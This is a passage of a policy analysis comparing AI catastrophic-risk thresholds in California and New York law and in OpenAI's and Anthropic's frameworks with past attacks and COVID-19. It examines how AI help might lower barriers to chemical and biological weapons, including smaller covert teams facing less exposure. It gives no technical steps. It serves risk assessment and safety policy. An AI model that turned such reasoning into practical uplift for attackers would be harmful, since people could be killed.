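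The next table applies these definitions to past events, as if in each case an AI model had given expert help to the people responsible and they had stayed in charge throughout. The answers would change if the model had acted alone.

The 1995 Tokyo subway attack, in which a cult released the nerve agent sarin, is usually said to have killed 14 people, including a victim who died in 2020, and severely injured about 50. The 2001 anthrax letters killed five people and sickened 17, according to the FBI. The official death toll of the September 11, 2001 attacks is 2,977, not counting the hijackers. A White House estimate put the damage from NotPetya, destructive malware that spread around the world in 2017, at about $10 billion. The World Health Organization estimated that COVID-19 led to 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. Other estimates differ by millions, but all are far above every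 threshold for a catastrophe.

| Event | California, and New York from 2027 | New York as passed in 2025 | OpenAI's "severe harm" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo sarin attack | Yes | Only if milder injuries count as serious | No |
| Anthrax letters | Not by casualties; possibly by cost | Not by casualties; possibly by cost | No |
| September 11 | Large enough, but the wrong kind | Large enough, kind doubtful | Yes |
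| NotPetya | Probably large enough, but the wrong kind | Large enough, kind doubtful | No |
| COVID-19 | Yes, if it had been a weapon | Yes, if it had been a weapon | Yes |

The Tokyo attack passes California's floor only because the law counts the injured as well as the dead. About 64 people were killed or severely injured. Whether the attack met New York's original floor of 100 would have depended on whether the law counted the nearly 1,000 others with milder symptoms, such as temporary vision problems. The attack falls short of OpenAI's floor because few of the thousands of people who went to hospital were gravely injured. OpenAI still tracks chemical weapons, in the same category as biological ones. It prioritizes biological tests because biological weapons could do more harm, and it uses the results as an indicator for both.

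The anthrax letters affected 22 people, fewer than half the number California requires. Cleaning the contaminated buildings was expensive, and some estimates of the total cost exceed $1 billion. Whether the attack meets the dollar threshold depends on whether a court would count cleaning as property damage. It also depends on whether the letters count as a single incident, because the attacker posted them in two batches three weeks apart.

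September 11 was far larger than either, yet a model that had helped the hijackers plan it would not pose a catastrophic risk under SB 53, because the attack involved no chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and people controlled it. New York's original bill is harder to apply because it covered a model that aided a crime, but only if the model acted with no meaningful human intervention. SB 1047 might have covered the attack through its catch-all for other grave harms.

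The narrower rule is defensible. The hijackers needed money, training and willingness to die much more than scientific expertise, so a model might not have helped them much. Developers would also learn little about what to test from a law that covered every large crime in which someone consulted a chatbot. But the rule's list reflects what lawmakers feared in 2025, and a model could help people cause mass deaths in a way that is not on it.

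Under SB 53, a cyberattack as damaging as NotPetya would count only if the model carried it out without meaningful human oversight. If a model helped hackers write destructive software and they launched it themselves, the damage would not count, however large it was. SB 1047 would have counted such damage if the model had given precise instructions for an attack on critical infrastructure. SB 53 should cover more attacks as models need less guidance, because a person who gives a model a target and then leaves it alone is arguably not overseeing it.

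The type of loss also matters. Much of NotPetya's cost came from interrupted business, and it isn't clear that lost sales count as "damage to, or loss of, property", though wiped computers and data probably do. The total cost was about ten times California's minimum, so the attack would meet that minimum if a little over a tenth of the cost was property damage.

COVID-19 was large enough to exceed every threshold. But California's law applies to weapons, so a pandemic of that size might not qualify if a model had helped a well-meaning laboratory create a virus that then escaped by accident. It could still qualify if the model had also evaded someone's control. OpenAI's definition of severe harm doesn't depend on intent.

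### Where the figures came from

None of these texts explains its figures. The sixteen opening findings of SB 53 and the ten in the amended RAISE Act give no reason for choosing 50 people or $1 billion. An early version of SB 1047 listed mass casualties and $500 million, according to a California State Senate analysis. An early draft of SB 53 raised the dollar figure to $1 billion and specified more than 100 people, according to a California State Assembly analysis, and by September 2025 the number of people had fallen to 50.

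Halving the number made the law broader, but lawmakers narrowed it in other ways. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* reports that the earlier draft covered harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" and damage to "rights in money or property". The final law covers only a single incident and only damage to, or loss of, property. Suppose one group used a model to carry out ten chemical attacks, each of which killed or seriously injured 30 people. The draft would probably have treated the attacks as one scheme with 300 victims, but the final law may treat them as ten incidents, each below the threshold. A long campaign of automated extortion that took $2 billion from thousands of victims could fall outside the law in the same way.

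Dividing the dollar threshold by the casualty threshold suggests that nobody derived the two from a common measure of harm. The draft of SB 53 set its floor at 100 casualties or $1 billion, a ratio of $10 million per casualty. Lawmakers then halved the casualties but left the dollar amount alone, doubling the ratio to $20 million. If they had been trying to keep the two thresholds equivalent, they would have changed both. OpenAI's floor, at the lowest reading of "thousands" and "hundreds of billions", works out at about $100 million per casualty. These figures aren't prices for a life, since injuries count too and the two thresholds needn't be equivalent.

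The published criticism predates these laws but applies to them. Kasirzadeh, who examined the first version of Anthropic's policy, objects that companies set such figures without clear or rigorous justification. She asks who has the authority to set the line, and why it should be 10,000 deaths rather than 100,000, or hundreds of billions of dollars rather than hundreds of millions. She also warns that a company could argue for a higher death threshold so that its own system falls into a lower risk level.

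Any cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, but a law needs one so that companies know what it covers. Most capability thresholds now contain no death toll, so manipulating the cutoff is less of a danger, because raising it would not move a model to a lower level. Raising it would matter more when companies choose which areas to track. A company that wanted to stop testing for some danger could argue that the worst plausible case would kill only hundreds.

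Kasirzadeh has two further objections to how Anthropic's 2023 definition handled causes. It required a model to cause the devastation "directly", which left out cases where AI was one of several causes, and it applied to models one at a time, although many models together could do harm that none would do alone. California's phrase "materially contribute" partly meets the first objection. The single-incident rule makes the second problem worse, because harm that builds up gradually may never produce one incident above the floor.

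She proposes that international groups of AI researchers, ethicists, economists and policymakers work out a justification for the figures and decide how often to revise them. California has no such process for its floor. Every year, the state must review its definitions of "frontier model" and of the developers the law covers, but it need not review its definition of "catastrophic risk". The $1 billion floor also isn't adjusted for inflation, whereas the $500 million in SB 1047 would have been. At 3% inflation, $1 billion would be worth about $740 million in today's money after ten years, so the law would gradually cover smaller disasters. In New York, the office that enforces the RAISE Act must report every year from 2028 and can recommend changes to any part of the act, including the floor.

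## What does it mean to compare a weapon with COVID-19 or a listed pathogen?

Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, CB-2, now covers weapons that could do as much harm as COVID-19, whereas in February 2026 it covered only those that could do far more. But Anthropic also raised the amount of help a model must give to meet the threshold, which on balance has probably become harder to reach. OpenAI compares novel weapons with a list of pathogens that the CDC drew up in 1999. The top category of that list contains no coronavirus, so the two companies could disagree about a new weapon as harmful as COVID-19.

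### Three versions of Anthropic's threshold

The threshold did not originally refer to a past event. Anthropic added it as CBRN-4 in version 2.1 of its policy, which took effect on March 31, 2025. A model would reach it by substantially helping the weapons programs of "moderately resourced" states that already had expert teams. The wording, which Anthropic kept in version 2.2, gave three examples of such help: designing novel weapons, substantially speeding up existing work and dramatically lowering technical barriers. A model could therefore qualify by helping a government develop a known weapon faster.

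Anthropic added the comparison with COVID-19 in version 3.0, the complete rewrite of February 2026. That version set the threshold at significant help with novel chemical or biological weapons that could do damage "far beyond" that of past catastrophes such as COVID-19. The actor no longer had to be a state. Anthropic also removed nuclear and radiological weapons from the threshold. It explained in a risk report that month that knowledge can speed up work on chemical and biological weapons much more, whereas access to materials limits work on nuclear and radiological weapons.

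According to the same risk report, Anthropic set the harm so high because people could deliberately engineer a novel weapon to be worse than anything comparable seen so far, including natural pandemics. For that harm to occur, a well-resourced group would have to try to build such a weapon, succeed, and then release it on purpose or by accident. Anthropic considered each step plausible but the whole sequence highly unlikely. It still prioritized the threat because of the possible damage.

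Version 3.3, which took effect on May 26, 2026, lowered the harm threshold to consequences "comparable to or worse than" those of COVID-19 and redefined what counts as help. Anthropic kept this wording in version 3.4 in July.

| Version | Actor | Help that counts | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1, March 2025 | State programs with moderate resources and expert teams | Substantial uplift, including faster work on existing weapons | No past event named |
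| 3.0, February 2026 | Threat actors, such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources | Significant help to make or obtain a weapon and use it | Far beyond COVID-19 |
| 3.3, May 2026 | A well-resourced team | Replacing a scarce, world-leading specialist, so that the team can do everything from design to use | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

The actor now described as "well-resourced" is probably weaker than the one previously described as "moderately resourced." Even a modest state weapons program would have more than the millions of dollars and recent PhDs in Anthropic's example. Anthropic says it has in mind teams that real attackers could realistically have.

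### Did the threshold become easier or harder to reach?

The February and May versions disagree in two of the four cases below. Each cell gives the version that a model would meet.

| What the model can do for the team | Weapon about as harmful as COVID-19 | Weapon far more harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Helps a lot, but the team still needs a leading specialist | Neither | February only |
| Replaces the specialist | May only | Both |

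Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card* (2026), calls the new threshold "strictly harder" to pass and a weakening of the policy. This is slightly overstated, because a model that replaces a specialist for a weapon only as bad as COVID-19 meets the May threshold but not the February one. But he is probably right in practice. A model will presumably be able to help such a team a lot before it can replace one of the few hundred best specialists in the world, so the case Anthropic dropped is likely to arise before the one it added. A team with a model that could replace such a specialist could also perhaps aim for the worse weapon, which the February version would have covered too. The lower harm requirement makes a difference only if a much worse weapon is much harder to make than one like COVID-19.

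The change matters most for people who already have some expertise. Two days after the revision, Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Opus 4.8 that it was uncertain how much the model might speed up weapons development by such people. The 2025 wording explicitly covered substantial acceleration, and February's "significantly help" could easily include it. The May wording covers it only if it makes the specialist unnecessary.

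#### A clarification or a revision?

The changelog for Anthropic's policy says that the change "revises" the threshold, while the system card calls it "a clarification of the intent" of the old one. The system card adds that Anthropic's earlier arguments for why a model had not crossed the old threshold would also show that it had not crossed the new one. That is probably true, but it would be true of any threshold that is harder to cross. The change matters for a later model that would have crossed the old threshold but doesn't cross the new one, and the system card does not address that case.

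Some evidence supports Anthropic's account of its intent. The February risk report, written three months before the change, compared the role AI might play to that of "a team of world-class human experts" who help to generate hypotheses and improve designs, so replacing rare expertise was already part of the concern. But the report doesn't support Anthropic's account when it comes to the required level of harm. It repeatedly referred to weapons worse than any seen before, and a weapon comparable to COVID-19 isn't one of those. Neither the changelog nor the system card explains why Anthropic lowered that requirement.

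Other readers have treated the change as substantive. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which covers a later risk report, lists the change among "the thresholds that moved". *Construct Validity of Claude Opus 4.8's System Card* questions whether Anthropic should have skipped new evaluations just after rewriting the threshold. Anthropic ran only automated tests on Opus 4.8, on the grounds that a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, had not reached CB-2. Anthropic later concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2 either, according to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*.

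Mowshowitz objects to the new test's substance as well as its label. The policy describes scarce human expertise as "currently the primary barrier" to novel weapons. He argues that the lack of a top virologist is only one of many barriers that together protect us, and that a well-funded state might succeed with second-rate virologists. He also doubts that a model must help with the whole process, from design to release, to be dangerous. He still sees why someone might prefer the new position, and hopes Anthropic would say so openly if a model crossed the old line but not the new one.

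This disagreement depends on why weapons programs fail. If such teams fail because they lack a few rare specialists, a model that only saves them time won't make them succeed, and a threshold that counted saved time would give false alarms. False alarms matter because, as the February report points out, blocking every use that might contribute to a novel weapon could hold back beneficial research in the life sciences. If teams instead fail because many smaller difficulties add up, a model could remove many of these and make an attack much more likely without replacing a leading specialist. The policy asserts the first account without offering evidence. Much of the evidence may be secret because the programs are secret.

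### "Comparable to COVID-19" is not one quantity

Even if everyone agreed that a weapon would kill four million people, whether it is comparable to COVID-19 would depend on how they counted the pandemic's deaths. Countries reported about 5.4 million COVID-19 deaths in 2020 and 2021, little more than a third of the World Health Organization's estimate of excess deaths for those years. Excess deaths are deaths above the number expected in normal times. The total includes people who died of COVID-19 without a diagnosis and people who died of something else because hospitals were full. Deaths that the restrictions prevented, such as some from road accidents, reduce the total.

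The economic estimates are even harder to compare. Anthropic cites several in its February risk report to show how much damage a pathogen can do.

| Measure | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Reported deaths | About 5.4 million | World, 2020 and 2021 |
| Reported deaths | About 7 million | World, since the start of the pandemic |
| Excess deaths, World Health Organization | 14.9 million, with a range of 13.3 to 16.6 million | World, 2020 and 2021 |
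| Lost output, United Nations, 2020 forecast | Nearly $8.5 trillion | World, 2020 and 2021 |
| Lost output, International Monetary Fund, 2022 | $13.8 trillion | World, up to 2024 |
| Total harm, Institute for Progress | $16 trillion, with a range of $10 to $22 trillion | United States alone, including a money value for lost life and health |

The estimate for the United States exceeds the two global estimates because it includes the monetary cost of death and illness as well as lost production. Forecasts also changed during the pandemic. In October 2020, the International Monetary Fund projected a loss of $28 trillion by 2025, about twice its later figure for the period up to 2024. These figures measure different things, and none of them is wrong. Anthropic's policy refers only to "consequences", without specifying which measure to use.

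Deaths and costs can also move in opposite directions. A government that closes schools and businesses early saves lives but reduces economic output. If a new pathogen led most governments to do this, it might kill 500,000 people and still cost $10 trillion, making it comparable to COVID-19 in cost but not in deaths.

#### The toll belongs to the outbreak, not only to the virus

A death toll depends on how many people a pathogen infects and what share of them it kills:

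deaths = number of people infected × share of infected people who die

COVID-19 killed a small share of the people it infected. Most estimates put the share below 1%, although it was much higher among old people. SARS, caused by a related coronavirus, killed nearly 800 of the roughly 8,000 people known to have caught it in 2002 and 2003, or about one in ten. Yet COVID-19 killed thousands of times as many people as SARS. People with COVID-19 often infected others before they felt ill, whereas people with SARS were most infectious after they fell ill, so hospitals could isolate them in time.

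The number of people infected, in turn, depends on what everyone else does. New Zealand, which closed its borders, had no more deaths than expected in 2020 and 2021, while Peru, facing the same virus, had one of the highest rates of excess deaths in the world. Vaccines reduced the share of infected people who died. Researchers at Imperial College London estimated that vaccination prevented 19.8 million deaths in its first year. Adding this to the World Health Organization's estimate suggests that the pandemic would have killed more than twice as many people by the end of 2021 without vaccines, though the calculation is rough because the two estimates come from different models.

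COVID-19 had spread for about a year before the first large vaccination campaigns began. Whether a new agent is comparable therefore depends on the conditions in which it would spread. If companies can now develop a vaccine in half the time, an agent would have to be more dangerous than the virus of 2019 to do the same damage, but a less dangerous one might be enough if people would no longer accept restrictions.

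Anthropic's footnote refers to weapons with the "potential" for such consequences, which makes the comparison even looser. A contagious agent might usually die out after a few hundred cases but have a 1% chance of causing a pandemic that kills 15 million people. Its expected death toll from the pandemic alone would be 150,000, a hundredth of COVID-19's, but it could kill as many people as COVID-19 did. The policy doesn't specify how likely the bad outcome must be, so whether this agent counts depends on how cautious the assessor is.

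The comparison almost never applies to chemical weapons. Chemicals don't spread from person to person, and Anthropic expects, in its February report, that an attacker would need many smaller attacks to reach a catastrophic scale. A model that could replace a world-leading specialist in chemical weapons would meet CB-2's criterion for help, but it is hard to see how the resulting weapon could rival a pandemic that killed millions. In practice, the threshold is about biological weapons, although its title also includes novel chemical ones.

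### OpenAI's "Class A" agents

OpenAI compares a threat with a biological agent, which avoids the problem of measuring a pandemic. Its Critical level for models that assist experts gives the example of a threat "comparable to a novel CDC Class A biological agent". The CDC's term is Category A, which is its top category. A novel agent can't already be on the CDC's list, so OpenAI presumably means one that would belong in that category.

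The list is older than the anthrax letters of 2001. In 1999, after the US Congress had given the CDC money to prepare for bioterrorism, the agency brought together experts in infectious disease, public health, intelligence and law enforcement to decide which agents hospitals and laboratories should prepare for first. It published the result in 2000. The CDC puts an agent in Category A, its highest priority, on these grounds:

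- it spreads easily from person to person, or an attacker could easily disseminate it;
- it causes high death rates and could have a major impact on public health;
- it might cause panic and social disruption;
- it requires special preparation by health authorities.

Six entries meet these criteria: anthrax, botulism, plague, smallpox, tularemia and the viral hemorrhagic fevers, which include Ebola. Category B contains agents that are somewhat easier to manage, and Category C contains emerging agents that someone might engineer for mass use in the future.

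The last two criteria for Category A depend on society as much as on the pathogen. An agent may need special preparation simply because nobody has stockpiled a drug against it. The list therefore doesn't fully separate an agent's danger from the response to it, though it separates them better than a death toll does.

#### How OpenAI's summary differs from the list

OpenAI summarizes the severity of a Class A agent as "high mortality, ease of transmission" and says that a novel threat of this severity could cause millions of deaths, with few safeguards available to society. Several agents on the CDC's Category A list don't fit this description. The CDC's definition also covers agents that are easily disseminated but don't normally spread between people, such as anthrax, botulism and tularemia. Safeguards also exist for some agents, including antibiotics for anthrax and plague and a vaccine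 for smallpox.

Which of the two comparisons a company applies to a new agent matters. The table compares three imaginary agents only by how harmful they are, not by how much a model helped.

| New agent | Anthropic, comparable to COVID-19 | OpenAI, by the CDC's criteria | OpenAI, by its own summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| As contagious and as lethal as the virus behind COVID-19 | Yes | Doubtful | Doubtful on mortality, yes on millions of deaths |
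| As lethal as anthrax and not contagious | Probably not | Yes | No |
| As contagious and as lethal as smallpox | Yes | Yes | Yes |

SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19 (first row), is a difficult case because it kills a much smaller share of the people it infects than untreated plague or smallpox does. An assessor who insisted on high mortality could conclude that a similar new virus was not comparable to a Class A agent, even though it might kill millions. OpenAI's list of risks suggests that the company would want to count such a virus, and it has room to do so because it gives the comparison only as an example.

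The other route to Critical applies when a model connected to laboratory equipment can make "a regulated or novel biological threat" without human intervention, even if the threat is less severe than a Class A agent. In its document for regulators, OpenAI gives "discovery of novel agents" as an example of what a model at the corresponding tier might do, again without a minimum severity. OpenAI thus sets a higher threshold for severity when a model assists an expert than when it works alone, perhaps because a fully automatic process would be alarming whatever it produced.

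#### What the list leaves out

Category A contains no coronavirus or influenza virus, although these two families have caused the worst new pandemics of the past century apart from HIV. The experts who compiled the list in 1999 were not trying to predict natural pandemics, but the omission is a reason for caution when a company uses the list as a general measure of how bad a pathogen can be.

The list also gives no numbers. Smallpox killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century and the anthrax letters killed five, yet both diseases have the same rank. The CDC didn't need to distinguish them because it wanted health authorities to be ready for either. A company can't use the category to judge whether a new agent could kill thousands or millions. Chemical weapons aren't on the list, and OpenAI offers no equivalent example for them, although its Critical level also covers chemistry.

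### What the two comparisons can settle about a new agent

COVID-19 shows, as no list of pathogens can, that a new pathogen can kill about 15 million people in two years despite modern medicine. It also provides a scale, in deaths and dollars, that people can debate. But an assessor can't tell from COVID-19 alone which new agents would do the same. That requires forecasting how the agent would spread, how people would respond and how soon a vaccine would arrive. The history of SARS suggests that a modest difference in when people become infectious can change the result by a factor of thousands.

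An assessor can start applying the CDC's criteria before anyone has fallen ill, by asking how deadly an agent is and how easily it spreads. Doctors have often recorded the answers for known agents, but nobody has done so for a novel one, and finding out could require dangerous experiments. The assessor would have to reason from related agents instead, which works better for a slightly altered virus than for something unlike anything on the list. Even a confident answer gives only a rank, because the list reflects the harm that experts expected from an attack rather than the harm that attacks have done.

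A company that tests a model also has no actual weapon to assess. It has to judge what a team might make with the model's help and then how bad that would be. Anthropic has so far avoided the second judgment. In February it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold because of the model's limited capabilities, and the later system card says Mythos Preview fell short because of weak scientific reasoning and strategic judgment. Neither decision depended on how a weapon would compare with COVID-19. The comparison will matter once a model can do the specialist's work, and Anthropic will then have to say which of COVID-19's many tolls it meant.

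## What do past attacks show about who could carry one out?

No novice, as the frameworks use the word, is publicly known to have killed large numbers of people with a biological weapon. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which was rich and had trained scientists, tried for years and failed. The FBI concluded that a government specialist sent the 2001 anthrax letters. The Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of people on its biological weapons. Researchers disagree about why the work proved so hard, and therefore about how much easier an AI model could make it.

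### Three cases

| | Aum's biological program | Anthrax letters | Soviet program |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | About a dozen leaders, with help from a cult of 10,000 | One, according to the FBI | About 70,000 at its height |
| Money | About $10 million | Little, since he had his employer's laboratory | About $35 billion |
| Time | About six years | Probably weeks, after a long career with anthrax | About 1928 to 1992 |
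| Outcome | No known victims | Five dead, 17 sick | Weapons made from about a dozen agents, with no confirmed use in war |

The two large sums are estimates from a 2014 book by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefense at George Mason University. The Soviet staff figure comes from Kenneth Alibek, a senior official of the program who later moved to the United States. Jonathan Tucker cites it in *Bioweapons from Russia*, published in Issues in Science and Technology.

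Much of what outsiders know about Aum's biological work comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011). Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led the study, and his team interviewed and wrote to former leaders of the cult. According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, Seiichi Endo, who ran the biological program, had a degree in agricultural and veterinary medicine and had gone on to doctoral studies in virology. Another senior member was a medical doctor. But the cult was trying to grow bacteria, and Danzig said in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) that this requires "a hands-on feel" that a virologist doesn't necessarily have.

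Bad management made matters worse. Aum's leaders exaggerated their progress to please the cult's guru, Shoko Asahara, and began producing material in bulk without evidence that it was harmful. In 1990 they dismantled their facilities because they expected a police raid. They had less to fear than they thought, because no Japanese law specifically banned making poison gas, according to Lawfare. The cult did succeed with chemical weapons. Its two sarin attacks, in 1994 and 1995, killed about 20 people.

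When it closed the anthrax case, the Justice Department (2010) concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's biodefense laboratory, had acted alone. He already had the training, the equipment and the anthrax. His intentions may have limited the death toll more than his abilities did. Some of the letters included a warning that they contained anthrax or advice to take an antibiotic, and prosecutors suspected that he wanted to revive interest in the vaccine he worked on.

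No court tested this account, because Ivins killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. The National Academy of Sciences, which reviewed the FBI's methods, concluded in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. If Ivins had helpers, or if someone else sent the letters, the case may not show what a lone expert can do.

*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) divides the program into two phases. Until about 1972 it used pathogens found in nature, and after that it also tried to improve them with genetic engineering. Its official records are still secret, and most of the public information comes from scientists in its civilian branch, who were not cleared to know about the highest-level decisions. The program's only well-known victims were Soviet citizens, at least 66 of whom died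 after anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979.

### Missing skill or bungling?

In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2012), Ben Ouagrham-Gormley attributes the results of past bioweapons programs largely to how they organized and managed their work, and finds that secrecy made both harder. She argues that a lack of written information was never the main obstacle, and applies the argument to AI in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*.

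Her best example is a Soviet anthrax weapon designed in Russia for production at a factory in Stepnogorsk, Kazakhstan. The factory received detailed instructions and samples, but its staff could not make the weapon until some of the designers came to work with them. Adapting the process to the site then took another three years. The whole effort took five, and the result still differed from the original.

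The missing element was what she calls tacit knowledge, know-how that people can't fully put into words. Individuals may have it without noticing what their hands are doing right. It can also be spread across a team, so that no member has all of it and much of it is lost when the team splits up. In her view, an AI model can supply only more written instructions, and a beginner can't tell when these are wrong.

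Bleek, who worked on the early stages of Danzig's study, puts more weight on Aum's mistakes. He writes that the cult's troubles had as much to do with "its often bungling approach" as with the difficulty of the weapons, and that later groups may be less inept. He wrote before modern chatbots existed, but others have since argued that they could supply what such a group lacks. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) points out that a good enough model, unlike a website, could answer people's questions when they get stuck and pass on know-how that is otherwise hard to find. The Belfer Center also expects language models to substitute for some knowledge that used to take decades of experience to gain.

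Stepnogorsk is weaker evidence against such an adviser than against a manual, because a model can answer questions. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doesn't mention whether the factory's staff could consult the designers remotely before the designers arrived. If they did and it didn't help, that would be strong evidence that an AI adviser wouldn't help either. Tucker had a similar worry about human advisers in 1999, when he warned that underpaid Russian weapons scientists might be "moonlighting by modem", advising foreign programs by email and fax.

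An AI adviser could have solved only some of Aum's problems. It might have told Endo what he didn't know about bacteria and, if anyone had asked, given reasons to doubt the leaders' reports of success. It probably couldn't have made the cult less afraid of the police or stopped Asahara from changing his mind. The leaders might also have ignored sensible advice, since the cult spent time on earthquake machines and giant mirrors in space.

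#### What each explanation predicts

If Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is right, AI will improve written plans much more than laboratory results. Experts will benefit somewhat because they can judge the advice, but they will still have to check it by experiment. Groups without a stable team will keep failing. If Aum's failures were instead avoidable mistakes, AI will most help persistent groups that have some training and money but poor judgment, and their laboratory results should improve as well as their plans.

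AI has quickly become more helpful for planning attacks. RAND (2024) found no statistically significant difference between attack plans that people wrote with and without language models. By September 2025, Anthropic reported that people with access to its Claude 4 models wrote much better plans, with far fewer critical errors, than people who had only the internet. This improvement is consistent with both explanations, so it isn't evidence for one over the other.

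Laboratory results would help, but an early experiment was too small to be conclusive. In 2024, Anthropic had eight people carry out basic biology procedures, some using Claude and others only the internet. Claude made no visible difference, but everyone did surprisingly well. The company took this as a hint that tacit knowledge may matter less than many people think, and helped fund a larger trial with novices. However, tacit knowledge probably matters least in basic procedures, and the experiment did not test whether people could sustain a long project.

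*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that safety assessments rely too much on tacit knowledge as a barrier. Brent and McKelvey cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out difficult chemical work to build a bomb. They also questioned three AI models from 2024 about a demanding laboratory task with a virus, and report that all three gave accurate guidance. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley could accept that result, since she holds that even error-free instructions don't give a person laboratory skills.

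The Norwegian's bomb is also evidence about chemistry rather than biology. Danzig distinguished sharply between the two, saying that a person with the right training can "follow the recipe" for a chemical weapon. Aum is the best evidence for this distinction, because the same leaders, with the same money and faults, succeeded with a chemical weapon and failed with biological ones. Yet Anthropic's CB-1 and OpenAI's High threshold each use one actor profile for both kinds of weapon. If Danzig is right, written help could make a novice dangerous with chemicals well before pathogens, and a company that tests mainly for biology could miss the change.

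#### One obstacle or many

Bleek also considers Aum's failure overdetermined, meaning that several other obstacles would have remained if the cult had overcome the one that stopped it. Whether this favors Ben Ouagrham-Gormley depends on how many of the obstacles a model can lower. Suppose a project has six stages and a group has a 30% chance of getting through each.

| What the model does | Chance of completing all six stages |
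|---|---|
| Nothing | About 1 in 1,400 |
| Raises one stage to 90% | About 1 in 460 |
| Raises every stage to 60% | About 1 in 21 |

Very good help at one stage triples the chance of success, whereas moderate help at every stage multiplies it by 64. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley criticizes existing assessments for looking only at the early stages of making a weapon, and the first two rows support her criticism. But the last row shows why a general-purpose adviser might matter more than earlier technologies, most of which made one step easier. The stages wouldn't be independent in practice, since a bad leader can spoil all of them, and a model is least able to correct that kind of fault.

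### Do the actor profiles fit the record?

Endo had too much training to count as a novice under OpenAI's High threshold, though he was still close to a beginner at the work he was trying to do. A model that could help a novice would presumably have helped him too. But a model could also have given him just enough help to succeed without being able to do the same for novices, and such a model would not reach the threshold.

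Aum doesn't fit Anthropic's profiles any better. The cult somewhat resembled the funded team in CB-2, but it failed with known weapons rather than novel ones, and its scientists had more training than the people CB-1 describes.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) compares the profiles of six developers as of that May. All six had a threshold for people with limited expertise, but they agreed much less about skilled actors. Microsoft had the finest scale, with three levels of skill. It rated a model as medium risk if the model gave an expert some help with a known weapon, and as high risk if it gave meaningful help to someone with a general scientific education. OpenAI's two levels leave out experts working with known weapons. Endo is hard to place even on Microsoft's scale, because it defines an expert as someone with doctoral-level education in "related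 fields", and the Aum case casts doubt on whether his field, virology, is related to growing bacteria.

A degree is a poor measure of skill here. A better one is which stages of the work a person has already done with the same kind of organism. By that measure, Endo was nearly a novice in the field he needed, despite his expertise in another. Most members of a real group would probably have similarly uneven experience. A company still has to set a cutoff for whom to recruit for a test, but it could set several and report the results for each.

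Ivins was an expert by any standard, but by the FBI's account he was dangerous because of where he worked as well as what he knew. The profiles leave out this kind of access. A model could have added little to his knowledge, and it couldn't have given an outsider his access. This supports OpenAI's decision to leave out experts working with known agents, at least for insiders like him. The case also doesn't show that a novice with a good adviser could do the same, since the adviser would have to make up for the novice's lack of a laboratory and anthrax as well as experience.

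Most profiles also omit how much time the attacker has. In the Forum's table, an earlier version of Anthropic's threshold for known weapons assumed an attacker with funding, up to a year and no specialized expertise at the start. The current CB-1 gives no time limit. A year would be short by historical standards. Stepnogorsk took five years with a superpower's backing, and Aum kept trying for about six. Danzig found it "striking that they kept coming back to this", referring to Aum. A group that can keep going after repeated failures has more chances to learn from a patient adviser, and a short test would not measure what it learned.

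#### Who would try?

The three cases also differ in what the actors wanted. Aum wanted an apocalypse, the Soviet Union wanted weapons for war, and Ivins, if he was guilty, may have wanted attention for a vaccine. Ability alone does not determine whether anyone attacks. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) reports that after Aum, several prominent officials and scholars predicted a mass-casualty attack with unconventional weapons within five or ten years. A quarter of a century later, none had happened. For states, Cross and Carus (2025) weigh technology against military usefulness and bureaucratic politics when they ask whether countries will adopt biological weapons.

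Anthropic's CB-2 no longer mentions state programs, but the company still worries about them. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) explains that Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions when it released Claude Fable 5, partly because several governments probably maintain weapons programs that such a model could speed up. The company also judged that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant uplift. The Soviet case suggests that a model might help a state move work between sites faster than Stepnogorsk did. A state with thousands of specialists doesn't need a model to replace a rare specialist, so a threshold based on replacement may not detect this kind of help.

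#### When the group itself changes

Every profile takes a fixed person or team as the starting point for judging what a model adds, but a model might also change how many people an attack requires. Each new member puts a covert group at greater risk of exposure, because that person might talk, quit or attract the police. Suppose a plan needs five outside specialists and each has a 10% chance of exposing it. The plan then has a 59% chance of staying secret. If a model can do the work of three of the specialists, that chance rises to 81%. The risk of an attack goes up by more than a third, even though the model has made nobody better at laboratory work.

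Ben Ouagrham-Gormley emphasizes that secrecy also slows learning, because members of a covert program can't freely share what they know. One person who consults a model about every part of a project avoids some of this problem, but has to do all the physical work without a team's shared experience. That person also leaves a record with the company providing the model, unless it runs on their own computers.

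A smaller group would also be harder to find afterwards. *FBI Closes Amerithrax Investigation* (Harvard National Security Journal, 2010) reports that the FBI's search for the sender of the anthrax letters involved 9,100 interviews on six continents, and that agents traced every scientist with access to Ivins's supply. Few people had that access, so agents could work through a list. They would have no such list for an attacker who had learned from an AI model and obtained the material some other way.

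## What past event is a dangerous cyber capability compared with?

The three big developers' frameworks name no past cyberattack. OpenAI's instead describes a type of operation, such as an attack on a well-defended target with little or no human guidance. In September 2026, OpenAI declared that a model had reached its Critical level, although no recorded cyberattack has caused close to the amount of damage that OpenAI calls severe.

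### Three attacks that could have served as anchors

Two worldwide outbreaks of malware in 2017 and an attack on Ukraine's power grid are the obvious candidates.

| Attack | What happened | Estimated cost | Deaths |
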